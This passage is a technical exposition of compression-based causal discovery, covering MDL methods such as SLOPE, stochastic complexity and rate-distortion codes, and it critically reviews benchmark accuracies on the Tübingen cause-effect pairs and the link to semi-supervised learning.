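Suppose a program could compute K(s) for every string s. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. Even with the first program built in, the second might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition requires more than a million, which is a contradiction. Searching directly for the shortest program fails too, because some candidates run forever and no general method can identify them all (the halting problem).

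An ordinary compression program gives an upper bound on K(s), since the compressed file and the decompressor together reproduce s. But nobody can tell how far K(s) is below this bound. This is a serious problem for causal discovery, which compares two complexities, because one bound can be smaller than another even if the complexities are in the opposite order.

### Two-part codes

The usual substitute is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. An investigator first chooses a class of models, then looks for the model M that minimises

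L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D | M) is the number that describe the data D with the model's help. An outcome to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 costs three.

Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. Under a fair-coin model, which has no parameters, the data take 1,000 bits. A biased-coin model needs about 5 bits to state the bias and 881 bits to encode the data, for a total of about 886. A model that lists every result leaves nothing else to encode, but takes 1,000 bits itself. MDL selects the biased-coin model because its total is the smallest.

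The total code length in the direction from X to Y covers a model of X, the values of X given that model, a model of Y given X, and the values of Y given X and that model. The investigator computes the same total with X and Y exchanged and infers the direction with the shorter total.

### SLOPE, step by step

Marx and Vreeken published a method of this kind, SLOPE, in 2017. To score the direction from X to Y, it proceeds as follows:

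1. Encode X as if every value in its range were equally likely. The cost depends on the number of observations and the precision of the measurements, but not on the shape of the distribution.
2. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X by least squares. SLOPE fits one function to all the data and can add local functions for parts of it. The model's cost covers the choice of functions and their parameters, each to a fixed precision.
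3. Encode the residuals as Gaussian noise. Larger residuals take more bits.
4. Add up the bits, repeat the procedure with X and Y exchanged, and compare the totals.

The released software also runs a significance test on the difference and can decline to answer, as Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, describes.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the totals differ. As in the earlier example, 1,000 parcels weigh anything from 0 to 10 kilograms with equal probability, and the scale is off by up to 1 kilogram either way, so the readings run from −1 to 11. Both variables are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and recorded to three decimal places. The model in each direction is a straight line with two parameters of 10 bits each.

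| Part of the code | Weight causes reading | Reading causes weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed cause | 9,966 bits | 9,966 bits |
| Line | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Residuals | 7,635 bits | 7,870 bits |
| Total | 17,621 bits | 17,856 bits |

The total is shorter in the causal direction because the readings have a wider range than the weights, not because the noise is independent of the weight. In kilograms, the residuals are almost equally large in both directions, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.57, but an error of the same size is a smaller share of the readings' range, so it takes fewer bits.

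Dividing each variable by its standard deviation instead leaves the gap at 235 bits. The residuals then take the same number of bits in both directions, but the weights span a narrower range than the readings, so they take fewer bits to encode as the supposed cause. With a straight line as the model, the total code is therefore shorter when the supposed cause is the variable with the narrower range relative to its standard deviation. Suppose that nearly all the parcels weigh close to 5 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a few weigh almost 0 or 10, so that both ranges stay the same. The code for the reverse direction is then shorter by about 350 bits. Like the slope-based method with a uniform reference, this code is sensitive to outliers.

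### Stochastic complexity

The 20 bits for the line are an arbitrary choice. Another investigator might allow 8 bits or 16 for each parameter, and such differences can decide close cases. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* avoids this choice by encoding the data with a whole class of models at once. The length of the code is

−log₂ P(D | best-fitting parameters) + log₂ R,

where R is the sum, over every possible dataset of the same size, of the probability that its own best-fitting parameters give it.

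For two coin tosses, the bias that best fits each result gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each mixed result a probability of 1/4. These probabilities sum to R = 2.5, so the code uses log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.3 bits more than the best-fitting model on every dataset. Two heads take 1.3 bits, and a head followed by a tail takes 3.3. Because the excess is the same for every dataset, no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. This holds even if the true distribution lies outside the model class.

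For the table of 100 cities, the best-fitting probabilities are the same in both directions and cancel, so only the complexity penalties differ. Encoding the altitudes and then the temperatures takes about 0.02 fewer bits than the reverse, regardless of the number of cities, as long as the proportions stay the same. The Bayesian comparison with uniform priors gave a similarly negligible preference. Stochastic complexity removes the arbitrary choice of how to write down the parameters, but the investigator still chooses the class of models.

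### Does a shorter total follow from the principle?

Janzing and Schölkopf had sketched the comparison of total code lengths in their 2008 paper, but doubted that it could be derived from the algorithmic Markov condition. The independence principle concerns the true P(X) and P(Y | X), whereas MDL uses estimates, and both estimates depend on the same sample of X. If most parcels in a sample weigh about 2 kilograms, the fitted curve will be accurate there and rough elsewhere, so it will contain information about the distribution of weights. The problem disappears only if the sample is large enough for the estimates to be as complex as the true distributions, which is impossible if no program can compute the true probabilities.

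Their remedy is to estimate the mechanism from a subsample, choosing the observations by their X values without looking at Y. The aim is for the subsample's X values not to reveal the distribution of X in the full data. If X causes Y, the estimates of the mechanism and of P(X) can then share no more information than the subsample's X values share with the estimate of P(X). If the two estimates share more, the investigator rejects X as the cause.

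For example, suppose a depot handles 1,000 types of parcel, some common and some rare in no particular pattern. The full records show which types are common, and listing them takes about 1,000 bits. The investigator then picks 50 parcels of every type and finds out which types usually arrive late. Since the subsample contains equal numbers of each type, it gives no information about which are common. If the late types are nevertheless exactly the rare ones, the two lists share about 1,000 bits. The type of parcel then cannot be an unconfounded cause of lateness with a mechanism independent of how common each type is. The depot's staff may, for instance, neglect the rare types.

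Subsampling deals with the dependence between the estimates, but the investigator still has to measure the information they share, which requires Kolmogorov complexity or a substitute for it. SLOPE and the other MDL methods instead compare the total description length for each causal direction.

Marx and Vreeken replied to the doubt in 2021 with a proof about these totals. They first point out a danger in counting the data at all. An ideal compressor that encodes one column and then the other given the first needs the same number of bits in either order, so any asymmetry has to come from describing the models separately. They therefore define the ideal two-part total as the sum of four lengths. Two describe the models, K(P(X)) for the cause and K(P(Y | X)) for the mechanism. The other two describe the columns of data, x and y, with the models' help: K(x | P(X)) for the first column and K(y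 | x, P(Y | X)) for the second. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaged over the possible data, K(x | P(X)) equals the Shannon entropy of X, up to a constant.
2. In the same way, K(y | x, P(Y | X)) averages to the entropy of Y given X.
3. The two entropies add up to the entropy of the pair, which is the same in both directions.

The data therefore add the same amount to both totals on average, leaving the difference between the models, as in the original inequality, which compares K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) with K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)). In the flour example, the models took 30 bits in the causal direction and 50 in the reverse. The settings and weights of 1,000 bags, recorded to the nearest gram, add about 5,370 bits to each, giving totals of about 5,400 and 5,420 bits.

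The proof uses the true distributions, so it does not remove the original worry about estimates from one finite sample. Marx and Vreeken assume that the model class contains the true distribution and that the estimates converge to it as the sample grows. The flour example suggests that these assumptions are demanding, because a code that wasted 1 per cent of the data bits in the causal direction but none in the reverse would add about 54 bits to the causal total, more than enough to reverse the answer.

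Marx and Vreeken warn that the code for the second model must not use the data on the first variable. Anyone who has seen the weights of 1,000 bags can estimate the centres and spread of the two bell curves, and from these the centre and steepness of the sorter's rule. Describing the sorter would then take almost no extra bits, and the 20-bit penalty on the reverse direction would vanish.

In some cases even the ideal totals are uninformative. In a stationary time series where each value depends only on the one before, the same mechanism operates at every step, so the mechanisms at different steps share all their information. Janzing and Schölkopf note that if the forward mechanism has only one stationary distribution, it also determines the backward mechanism. The backward mechanism is then no more complex than the forward one, up to a constant.

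### Neural networks as the model

SLOPE fits curves from a short list, so a mechanism with an unusual shape leaves large residuals. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a small neural network that predicts the average and spread of the effect for each value of the cause. The network's complexity is hard to measure, since writing out all its weights precisely would take far more bits than most datasets justify.

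Their solution is to specify each weight only as precisely as the data require. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior for every weight. The sender then describes each weight by a bell curve of acceptable values instead of a single number, and the length of this description is the relative entropy between the curve and the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, specifying a weight near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, while a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 6.6. A weight that does not affect the predictions can keep its prior and takes no bits. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and the data.

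The result is an upper bound on the code length that corresponds to the marginal likelihood, so the method approximates the Bayesian comparison of the two directions. The gap between the bound and the exact code length can differ between directions. Tran and colleagues prove that the marginal likelihoods of their two models differ for at least one dataset, but this does not guarantee that the true causal direction has the shorter code.

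They standardise the cause and encode it with a Gaussian distribution, which they acknowledge may favour causes that are closer to Gaussian. Under this code, any standardised variable takes about 2.05 bits per observation, plus a constant for the precision, whatever its distribution. A uniformly distributed cause needs only 1.79 bits plus the same constant, so the Gaussian code uses about 250 bits more than necessary in a sample of 1,000.

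### A better code for the cause

*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* argues that this weakness is general. SLOPE encodes every cause as if it were evenly spread, and other methods also impose a fixed shape on the cause's distribution or assume that both variables have the same code length. The decision then depends almost entirely on the code for the effect given the cause. In the flour example, counting only the parameters of the conditional distributions would favour the wrong direction, since the sorter takes 20 bits and the filling machine 30. The reverse direction is longer overall because the distribution of the weights takes another 30 bits.

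The paper's alternative comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe data to within a given error. The error should be small enough to preserve the shape of the distribution but not so small that the code records random detail. The paper sets the error with a standard rule for histograms, which makes each bar's width twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of the sample size. With 1,000 observations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bars are 0.1 wide.

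The method then estimates how quickly the code length grows as the bars become narrower. Halving the width adds about one bit per observation for a continuous variable, but eventually adds nothing for a variable with a few separate values, because each value already has its own bar. The code length of the cause is this growth rate times the number of bits that the chosen precision requires. The effect still has a SLOPE-like code with a fitted curve and Gaussian residuals.

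The results support only part of the reasoning behind the method. On the Tübingen pairs, the code for the marginal distribution and the code for the mechanism were each informative about the causal direction. The independence principle suggests that they should also compensate for each other, so that when one wrongly favours the reverse direction, the other favours the causal direction more strongly, but the results did not show this.

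### Defining causes by compression

The methods so far use code lengths to find a causal direction that exists independently of the code. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* instead uses the code to define a weaker kind of causation, for cases where the true direction cannot be identified. X "algorithmically causes" Y if the selected program computes Y's probabilities from X and has no part that computes X's probabilities from Y.

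Wendong and colleagues make program length computable by allowing only programs from a restricted class that always halt. The class can still express every distribution to a given precision. The length of the shortest such program plus the length of the encoded data is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The programs can store a mechanism once and reuse it in several environments.

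The earlier example of two countries shows why this distinguishes cause from effect. The countries differed only in their share of low cities, so in the causal direction a program needs to store four numbers: each country's share and the two probabilities of being warm, which are the same in both countries. In the reverse direction, all three numbers differ between the countries, so the program needs to store six. At 10 bits per number, the causal direction saves 20 bits.

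The selected program also depends on the amount of data. In one simulation, with 10 environments and seven distinct distributions of the cause, the shortest code used more distributions as observations per environment grew. With few observations, treating two similar distributions as one gives a shorter code than storing both. With unlimited data, the program's length becomes negligible and only the fit matters, so two directions that fit equally well are again indistinguishable.

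The choice of computer matters more than it does for Kolmogorov complexity, because lengths on two restricted computers may differ by more than a constant. A computer that stores every distribution as a full table of probabilities gives them all the same length, so length cannot distinguish them. Wendong and colleagues accept this choice as the subjective element in their approach, in place of the usual assumptions about the form of the mechanism.

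### How the model class decides the answer

Other MDL methods make a similar choice when they select a family of curves. Like SLOPE, LCUBE (2025) fits by least squares, encodes the residuals as Gaussian and ignores the shape of the cause's distribution. It differs mainly in its curves, which are splines made of smoothly joined cubic pieces. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* tested both methods and its own on the same simulated pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each found the right direction.

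| Simulated data | SLOPE | LCUBE | Rate-distortion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 18 | 100 | 49 |
| Multiplicative noise | 7 | 100 | 6 |
| Mixture of mechanisms | 89 | 33 | 89 |

SLOPE's accuracy of 7 per cent on the multiplicative pairs is as far from chance as 93 per cent would be. The pairs contain a strong asymmetry, but SLOPE's code is consistently shorter in the reverse direction. A large difference between two code lengths is therefore evidence of causal direction only if the code suits the mechanism. With real data, an investigator usually does not know which row of the table applies.

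### A general-purpose compressor

Using ordinary file-compression software avoids having to choose a family of curves. Stienstra's *One Ruler*, a preliminary single-author paper, tests a method with no fitted parameters. The method rounds each variable to 256 levels, sorts the values of Y by the corresponding values of X, takes the differences between neighbours and compresses them with the program bz2. If Y depends smoothly on X, neighbouring values are similar and the differences compress well. The method repeats this with X and Y exchanged and adjusts for how well each variable compresses unsorted. It infers that X causes Y if sorting Y by X improves compression more than sorting X by Y.

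Stienstra preregistered a test of the theory. If the relation is reversible and free of noise, each column determines the other, so the description of Y given X should be no shorter than that of X given Y. The method's accuracy should then be about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Its mean accuracy was 27.6 per cent.

This average exaggerates the failure, because the method counts ties as errors. For linear functions every pair was a tie, as the theory predicts, so accuracy was 0 per cent. The real problem is that accuracy was also 0 per cent for cubic functions and 78 per cent for an S-shaped function (tanh), although neither should have favoured a direction. Stienstra attributes this to rounding, since a grid of 256 equal steps interacts with the curvature of the function.

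The slope-based methods find a direction in noise-free relations, but they rely on an assumption about the distribution of the cause, not on the encoded length of one column given the other. Stienstra concludes that the compressor's score mixes a real signal with the same kind of geometric cue, so it is a useful rule of thumb but not a clean measure of algorithmic asymmetry.

The score did contain information about confounding that SLOPE's lacked. In a simulation with 500 directly caused pairs and 500 confounded pairs, the score's median size was 0.082 for the direct pairs and 0.013 for the confounded ones, so a score near zero suggested a hidden common cause. SLOPE's confidence measure was slightly higher for the confounded pairs.

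The compressor and SLOPE disagreed most on categorical data. In half of the 100 simulated pairs, several values of the cause always led to the same effect, and in the other half one value of the cause could lead to several effects at random. The compressor was right about every pair of the first kind and wrong about every pair of the second, while SLOPE did the opposite. According to Stienstra, the compressor detects which variable is more nearly determined by the other, and this need not be the effect.

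## Evidence from cause-effect pairs with known directions

The Tübingen pairs are the usual test of whether two-variable methods work on real data. The collection began with eight pairs for a competition in 2008. Mooij and colleagues expanded it to 100 pairs from 37 datasets, and the Max Planck Institute's *Database with cause-effect pairs* now lists 108. Besides altitude and temperature, it includes the age and shell weight of abalone (a sea snail), the size and monthly rent of apartments, and the cement content and strength of concrete.

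### Obvious directions and related pairs

Mooij and colleagues chose only pairs whose direction they considered known or obvious. They could seldom check a direction by experiment, often because the system that produced the data no longer existed, so they imagined interventions instead. For altitude and hours of sunshine, they reasoned that lifting a sensor above the clouds would increase the recorded hours of sunshine, while installing an artificial sun would not change the altitude.

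Some directions are less obvious. The benchmark lists a country's income per head as a cause of its life expectancy, although healthier people may also earn more, and the stock returns of Hang Seng Bank as a cause of those of HSBC. The Max Planck Institute does not guarantee that every listed direction is correct, and Mooij and colleagues accept that hidden common causes and selection may explain part of the dependence in some pairs. A perfect method might therefore score less than 100 per cent.

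Many pairs are also closely related. Seven of them link age to different measurements, such as length and whole weight, of the same set of abalone. A method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right too, so counting seven successes would exaggerate the evidence. Mooij and colleagues give each of the seven a weight of 1/7, so that together they count as one pair. Twelve pairs of country statistics each have a weight of 1/12. A method's weighted accuracy is the total weight of the pairs it gets right divided by the total weight of all pairs. The 95 pairs they scored, which exclude five with a multidimensional variable, amount to only about 37 independent pairs.

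### The first large comparison

When it had to choose a direction for every pair, the original additive noise method was right on 63 ± 10 per cent of them. A variant that measures the dependence of the residuals differently reached 69 ± 10 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mooij and colleagues also checked whether the methods were right more often when their confidence was higher. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The original method had the higher AUC, 0.74 against 0.68.

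These scores are only weak evidence that the methods beat guessing. Coin tosses for 37 independent pairs would get at least 23 right, or 62 per cent, about 9 per cent of the time. Mooij and colleagues also compared 37 methods, so one was likely to do well by luck. They estimated that it would take about 120 independent pairs to show that a method with 65 per cent accuracy was better than chance.

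Earlier studies had reported about 80 per cent accuracy for information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), the slope-based method. On the larger benchmark, with stricter weights, the original versions beat chance by a smaller margin. Mooij and colleagues also standardised the data and then added random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth, far too small to affect any real relationship. This reduced the accuracy of the original versions to chance when they used a uniform reference distribution.

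Rounding is a likely reason. When two people have the same recorded age, the slope between them is undefined and the method ignores it. Adding noise gives each person a slightly different age, so the slopes between neighbours become enormous and can dominate the average. Mooij and colleagues could not explain all the variation between versions of the method, and called the method's better-than-chance results on the benchmark "somewhat of a mystery".

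### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations use different subsets of the benchmark and different rules, as the table shows.

| Evaluation | Pairs scored | If a method gives no answer | Preparation of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooij and colleagues | 95 | Wrong | Standardised |
| Stienstra | 102 (100 for SLOPE) | Wrong | As each method requires |
| Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause* | 102 | Half right | Some methods see at most 2,000 or 5,000 observations |
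| Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026), in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* | 99 (none with a binary variable) | Methods must answer | Standardised |

*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* adds a fifth evaluation, comparing its method with 17 others that have public code. The next table gives weighted accuracies in percent.

| Method | Stienstra | *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* | Blöbaum and colleagues | Klippert and colleagues |
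|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 77.2 | 73.3 | – | – |
| SLOPPY | – | 72.6 | 69.8 | – |
| Plain compressor | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| Rate-distortion | – | 71.9 | – | – |
| RECI | 70.7 | 70.5 | 63.7 | – |
| IGCI, uniform reference | 66.1 | – | – | – |
| IGCI, Gaussian reference | 54.5 | – | – | – |
| QCCD | – | 69.6 | – | 77.1 |
| ROCHE | – | 53.0 | – | 77.3 |
| LOSCAR | – | – | – | 71.7 |
| FoundCause | – | – | 68.4 | 61.0 |
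| CDFM | – | – | 57.4 | 62.3 |

SLOPPY is a later method from the SLOPE team. RECI predicts each variable from the other and takes the one with the smaller prediction error as the effect. QCCD is a description-length method that encodes quantiles of the effect. ROCHE allows for noise whose spread depends on the cause and for occasional extreme values. The last three methods use large pretrained models.

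SLOPE (2017), QCCD (2020) and ROCHE (2024) have the highest scores, all about 77 per cent. The newest evaluation, by Klippert and colleagues in October 2026, has no higher score. With 37 independent pairs, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences within a column could be due to chance.

Scores can differ more between columns than between methods. ROCHE scores 77.3 per cent in one evaluation and 53.0 per cent in another. The choice of pairs and the standardisation may explain part of this gap, but a gap this large makes it unsafe to compare scores from different papers.

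Stienstra compared SLOPE and the compressor on the same 100 pairs. Both were right on 53 and both were wrong on 13. SLOPE alone was right on 20 and the compressor alone on 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The compressor's weighted accuracy has a 95 per cent interval of 63 to 85 per cent, which includes the accuracy of every method in that column except IGCI with a Gaussian reference.

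### Pretrained models

FoundCause is a neural network with about 139 million parameters. Blöbaum and colleagues trained it only on simulated causal systems, for which they knew the correct graph. It can estimate the probability of every possible arrow in the graph for a new dataset without further training. They also give it 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including some that measure asymmetry between the two.

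FoundCause got 78 of the 102 Tübingen pairs right (76.5 per cent), the highest unweighted accuracy in that evaluation. CDFM, another network trained on simulated systems, came second with 67.6 per cent, and SLOPPY scored 60.3 per cent. When the pairs are weighted, FoundCause falls to 68.4 per cent and SLOPPY rises to 69.8 per cent. FoundCause therefore tends to err on pairs that represent a whole dataset, and many of its correct answers come from groups of related pairs.

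LOSCAR uses a pretrained model, TabPFN, in a more limited role. TabPFN learned to predict missing columns of tables, and Klippert and colleagues use it without retraining to estimate the average and spread of the effect at each value of the supposed cause. They then divide the residuals by the estimated spread and test whether the result is independent of the supposed cause. Unlike FoundCause, LOSCAR bases its decision about direction on an explicit assumption about the noise.

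Brogueira and Figueiredo trained a network on artificial exchangeable pairs and report that it performs competitively on the Tübingen pairs. They consider this strong evidence that their model of the data is realistic. But the network could have learned to recognise the particular distributions and functions they chose, so its success does not show whether drawing the cause and the mechanism separately matters.

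### Abstention and tuning

SLOPE's published accuracy is 82.4 per cent, about 5 points higher than when it must choose a direction for every pair. Stienstra traced the difference to pairs that SLOPE declined to answer. Its developers' stored results give an accuracy of 81.7 per cent when scored only on the pairs that it answered.

SLOPE had declined just two pairs, but their weight is large enough to affect accuracy considerably. If a method gets two of the 37 independent pairs wrong and an evaluator leaves them out, its accuracy rises from 77.2 to 81.6 per cent.

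Abstaining is reasonable in practice, since a wrong causal direction can be worse than none. The compressor's accuracy was 89 per cent on the quarter of pairs where its confidence was highest, 88 per cent on the top half, and 78 per cent on the top three-quarters. An accuracy figure is therefore informative only with the share of pairs for which the method gave a direction.

Tuning on the benchmark can also raise a score. RECI's developers tried several ways of dividing the data and several kinds of curves, and reported the best results. Stienstra found that choosing the kind of curve beforehand reduces accuracy to between 63 and 65 per cent. The 70.7 per cent in the table comes from the kind of curve that the developers found best on the real pairs, so it still benefits from their knowledge of the answers. Blöbaum and colleagues used a different curve and got 63.7 per cent.

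Papers often quote 77.5 per cent for RECI, but Stienstra could not find that result in the original publication. The closest figure there, 77.72 per cent, is for an additive noise method on simulated data.

The accuracy of the rate-distortion method also depends on the rule used to set the width of histogram bars. It is 71.9 per cent with the default rule and between 67.4 and 68.0 per cent with three other standard rules. The default can be justified independently of the benchmark, because it makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

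Significance tests can also overstate the evidence. Stienstra gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the compressor, which is the probability of getting at least 76 of 102 independent pairs right by tossing a coin. But the compressor got only 68 right. Its accuracy of 74.7 per cent is weighted because the pairs are not independent. If we treat the benchmark as 37 independent pairs, the compressor's score corresponds to about 28 correct answers, and a coin would do at least that well about once in 800 attempts. That is still good evidence that the compressor does better than guessing, since Stienstra fixed the method before running it.

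### Clues in the measurements

A method can beat chance without detecting anything about mechanisms. In the published version of the benchmark, age is the cause in 19 of the 100 pairs, and those 19 carry about a sixth of the total weight. Studies usually record age in whole years, and when they include people of all ages, the ages are spread fairly evenly. Heights and blood pressures instead cluster around an average, with a few extreme values. A rule that always picks the more coarsely recorded or more evenly spread variable as the cause could be right about many of these pairs.

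One of the most successful versions of IGCI on the benchmark divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and takes the variable with the smaller ratio as the effect. An evenly spread variable has a ratio of about 0.29, while 1,000 observations from a bell curve typically have a ratio of about 0.15. The method uses no information about which values of X occur with which values of Y. Mooij and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on their simulated pairs.

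This clue could have a causal origin, because evenly spread causes that pass through curved mechanisms tend to produce less evenly spread effects. IGCI is based on this reasoning. But the data collectors' choices could produce the same pattern, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The compressor also relies on the shapes of the distributions. Its accuracy fell by 16 points when Stienstra replaced every value with its rank, which keeps the order of the observations but makes both variables evenly spread.

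Coarse recording can also mislead a method. The compressor was right on only 42 per cent of pairs in which the variable with fewer distinct values had between 15 and 50, about a third of all pairs, compared with about 80 per cent when both variables had more than 50. Sorting by a variable with few values produces long runs that compress well, whichever variable is the cause. The compressor also needs many observations. When Stienstra reduced the longer datasets to 30 observations, accuracy fell to chance. With up to 250 observations, it was between about 55 and 61 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent on the same pairs at full length.

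Causes in the benchmark tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* tests whether this explains its method's success. The test keeps only pairs in which each variable has at least a third as many distinct values as observations. On these pairs the method's AUC was 0.845, slightly higher than the 0.82 on the whole benchmark, so the difference in distinct values is not the whole explanation. However, the pairs kept have only 39 per cent of the total weight, equivalent to about 14 independent pairs.

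The same paper looks at which part of the description length identifies the direction. Four earlier methods compare the code lengths of the two variables as well as those of the two mechanisms. With only the code lengths of the supposed causes, their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. With both parts, it was between 0.68 and 0.81. Their success therefore comes almost entirely from the mechanism's part, which mostly measures how well a fairly simple model predicts one variable from the other. This supports the claim that effects are easier to predict from causes than causes from effects, at least with these models, but it is not direct evidence that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism share no information.

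The success of additive noise methods supports the independence principle only indirectly as well, since the independence of the noise is a separate claim.

### Simulated pairs

In simulated data, the investigator controls whether the principle holds. Mooij and colleagues used random smooth functions to draw the cause's distribution and the mechanism separately, then added a small measurement error to both variables. Apart from this error, the principle holds by construction. They generated 100 cause-effect pairs, each with 1,000 observations, for each of four scenarios: a default, one with little noise, one with a nearly Gaussian cause, and one with a confounder.

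The best additive noise methods chose the correct direction for 63 to 85 per cent of pairs across the benchmark and all four simulated scenarios, even though the simulated noise was not strictly additive. No version of IGCI did well with a uniform reference distribution. With a Gaussian reference, its accuracy ranged from below chance in the default scenario to over 90 per cent when the cause was nearly Gaussian. Mooij and colleagues concluded that IGCI responds to features that match the causal direction in some settings and the reverse direction in others.

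SLOPE is one of the best methods on the real pairs but does no better than guessing here. Stienstra measured its accuracy at 45 to 47 per cent in the three scenarios without a confounder. A later version of SLOPE that can mix several kinds of functions reached 81 per cent in the low-noise scenario, but only 71.1 per cent on the Tübingen pairs, 6 points below the original.

A method can score perfectly on simulated data that closely match its assumptions. SKEWD is designed for skewed noise, which has a longer tail on one side. Two of its developers also created six simulated datasets with skewed noise, 1,000 pairs in total. In the evaluation by Klippert and colleagues, SKEWD was right on all 1,000 of these pairs and on 46 per cent of the Tübingen pairs. LOSCAR, which makes weaker assumptions about the noise, averaged 90 per cent across 19 benchmarks, one of them from Tübingen.

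Skewed noise can also reverse a method's answers. QCCD was right on 96 per cent of pairs in a simulation where the cause affects both the average and the spread of the effect. Its accuracy fell to 21.5 per cent when the noise was strongly skewed and to 11 per cent when it was extremely skewed. The cause's distribution still gave no information about the mechanism in the simulations with skewed noise.

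In the confounded scenario, the principle fails for the observed pair because a hidden variable influences both X and Y about as strongly as X influences Y. If the methods worked by detecting independence between P(X) and P(Y | X), we might expect them to do worse there. LOSCAR was right on 82 per cent of the confounded pairs and 79 per cent of the default ones. CDFM was right on 68 and 52 per cent respectively, and FoundCause, whose training included confounders, on 47 and 54 per cent. A method's accuracy on a set of pairs therefore does not reliably indicate whether the principle holds for them.

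### What would count against the principle

If a method fails on simulated data with separately drawn causes and mechanisms, the failure is evidence against the method, not the principle, because the principle is true of those data. A failure on a real pair could come from a poor choice of model, a confounder, feedback between the variables, or a wrong label in the benchmark.

Evidence against the principle would have to show that causes and mechanisms regularly share information. Finding it would require unconfounded real pairs whose directions are known from experiments, and a measure of shared information that works on simulated pairs with many kinds of mechanisms. If this measure were often high in the causal direction, the principle would be false as a general rule. If it were low in both directions, the principle could still be true but would not help identify causes, as is already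 the case for linear relations between Gaussian variables.

The closest existing result comes from *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, which did not find the compensation between the two codes described in the previous section. This is slight evidence against the principle, because compensation is a more specific prediction than above-chance accuracy. But the test relies on a short list of curves and on Gaussian residuals, and a code this crude for the mechanism could hide the effect.

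If defenders of the principle claim only that it usually holds, a few clear violations, such as doctors matching doses to a response curve, do not refute it. The question is then how often it fails. The Tübingen pairs cannot show this, however many methods researchers test on them, because Mooij and colleagues selected pairs with obvious directions, which may differ from the pairs scientists argue about. The effect of altitude on temperature is easy to label partly because nobody adjusts a town's altitude in response to its temperature. Where people, organisms or markets do adjust a cause in response to its effect, the direction is harder to label and the principle is more likely to fail.

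## Evidence from prediction tasks and changing conditions

The Tübingen pairs test whether a method can find an unknown causal direction. When the direction is already known, researchers can also test the independence principle by using it to predict which learning methods will work.

A learning program usually needs labelled examples, which contain both the input X and the output Y that it should predict. Labels can be hard to get, since a doctor may have to diagnose each patient, but inputs are often easy to collect. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled inputs.

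Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that the benefit of unlabelled inputs depends on the causal direction. Predicting Y from X is causal if X causes Y, and anticausal if Y causes X. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), but prediction requires P(Y | X). If X is the cause, the principle implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. If X is the effect, the two distributions may share information, so the extra inputs may help.

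The earlier flour example, with its two bell curves centred on 490 and 510 grams, shows both cases. Suppose we want to infer the machine's setting from a bag's weight and have only two labelled bags, a 496-gram bag from the low setting and a 514-gram bag from the high setting. A boundary halfway between them, at 505 grams, misclassifies about 8 per cent of bags. A thousand unlabelled weights would reveal two humps with a valley at 500 grams, and moving the boundary there would cut the error to 2.3 per cent.

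Now suppose a sorter labels the bags by weight, and somebody set its boundary at 507 grams without looking at the bags. The weights have the same two humps, but the valley between them gives no information about the sorter, and a program that put its boundary there would be wrong.

Many semi-supervised methods assume that points in the same cluster have the same label, or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few points. Schölkopf and colleagues note that both assumptions link P(X) to P(Y | X), a link that the principle rules out when X is the cause.

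### Why unlabelled causes drop out

As before, let θ be the parameters of the cause and ψ those of the mechanism. The prediction follows from Bayes' rule if θ and ψ are independent under the prior, so that it is p(θ)p(ψ).

1. If X causes Y, a labelled pair has probability p(x | θ)p(y | x, ψ), and an unlabelled input has probability p(x | θ).
2. No factor contains both θ and ψ, so the updated distribution of ψ is proportional to p(ψ) times the product of p(y | x, ψ) over the labelled pairs. The unlabelled inputs do not appear in it.
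3. If Y causes X, an unlabelled input has probability Σ p(y | θ)p(x | y, ψ), summed over the possible labels y. This contains both θ and ψ, so the input can change beliefs about the mechanism.

*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which the parameters of the cause and the mechanism were drawn at random. When the learner's priors on the two were independent, extra observations of the cause did not affect what it concluded about the mechanism. When the prior linked them, extra observations slowed learning, and more of them slowed it further.

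*On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that, in certain parametric models, the prediction error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/m in causal prediction and 1/(m + n) in anticausal prediction, where m is the number of labelled examples and n the number of unlabelled ones. With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, these factors are 1/100 and 1/10,000.

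### The 2012 comparison of published results

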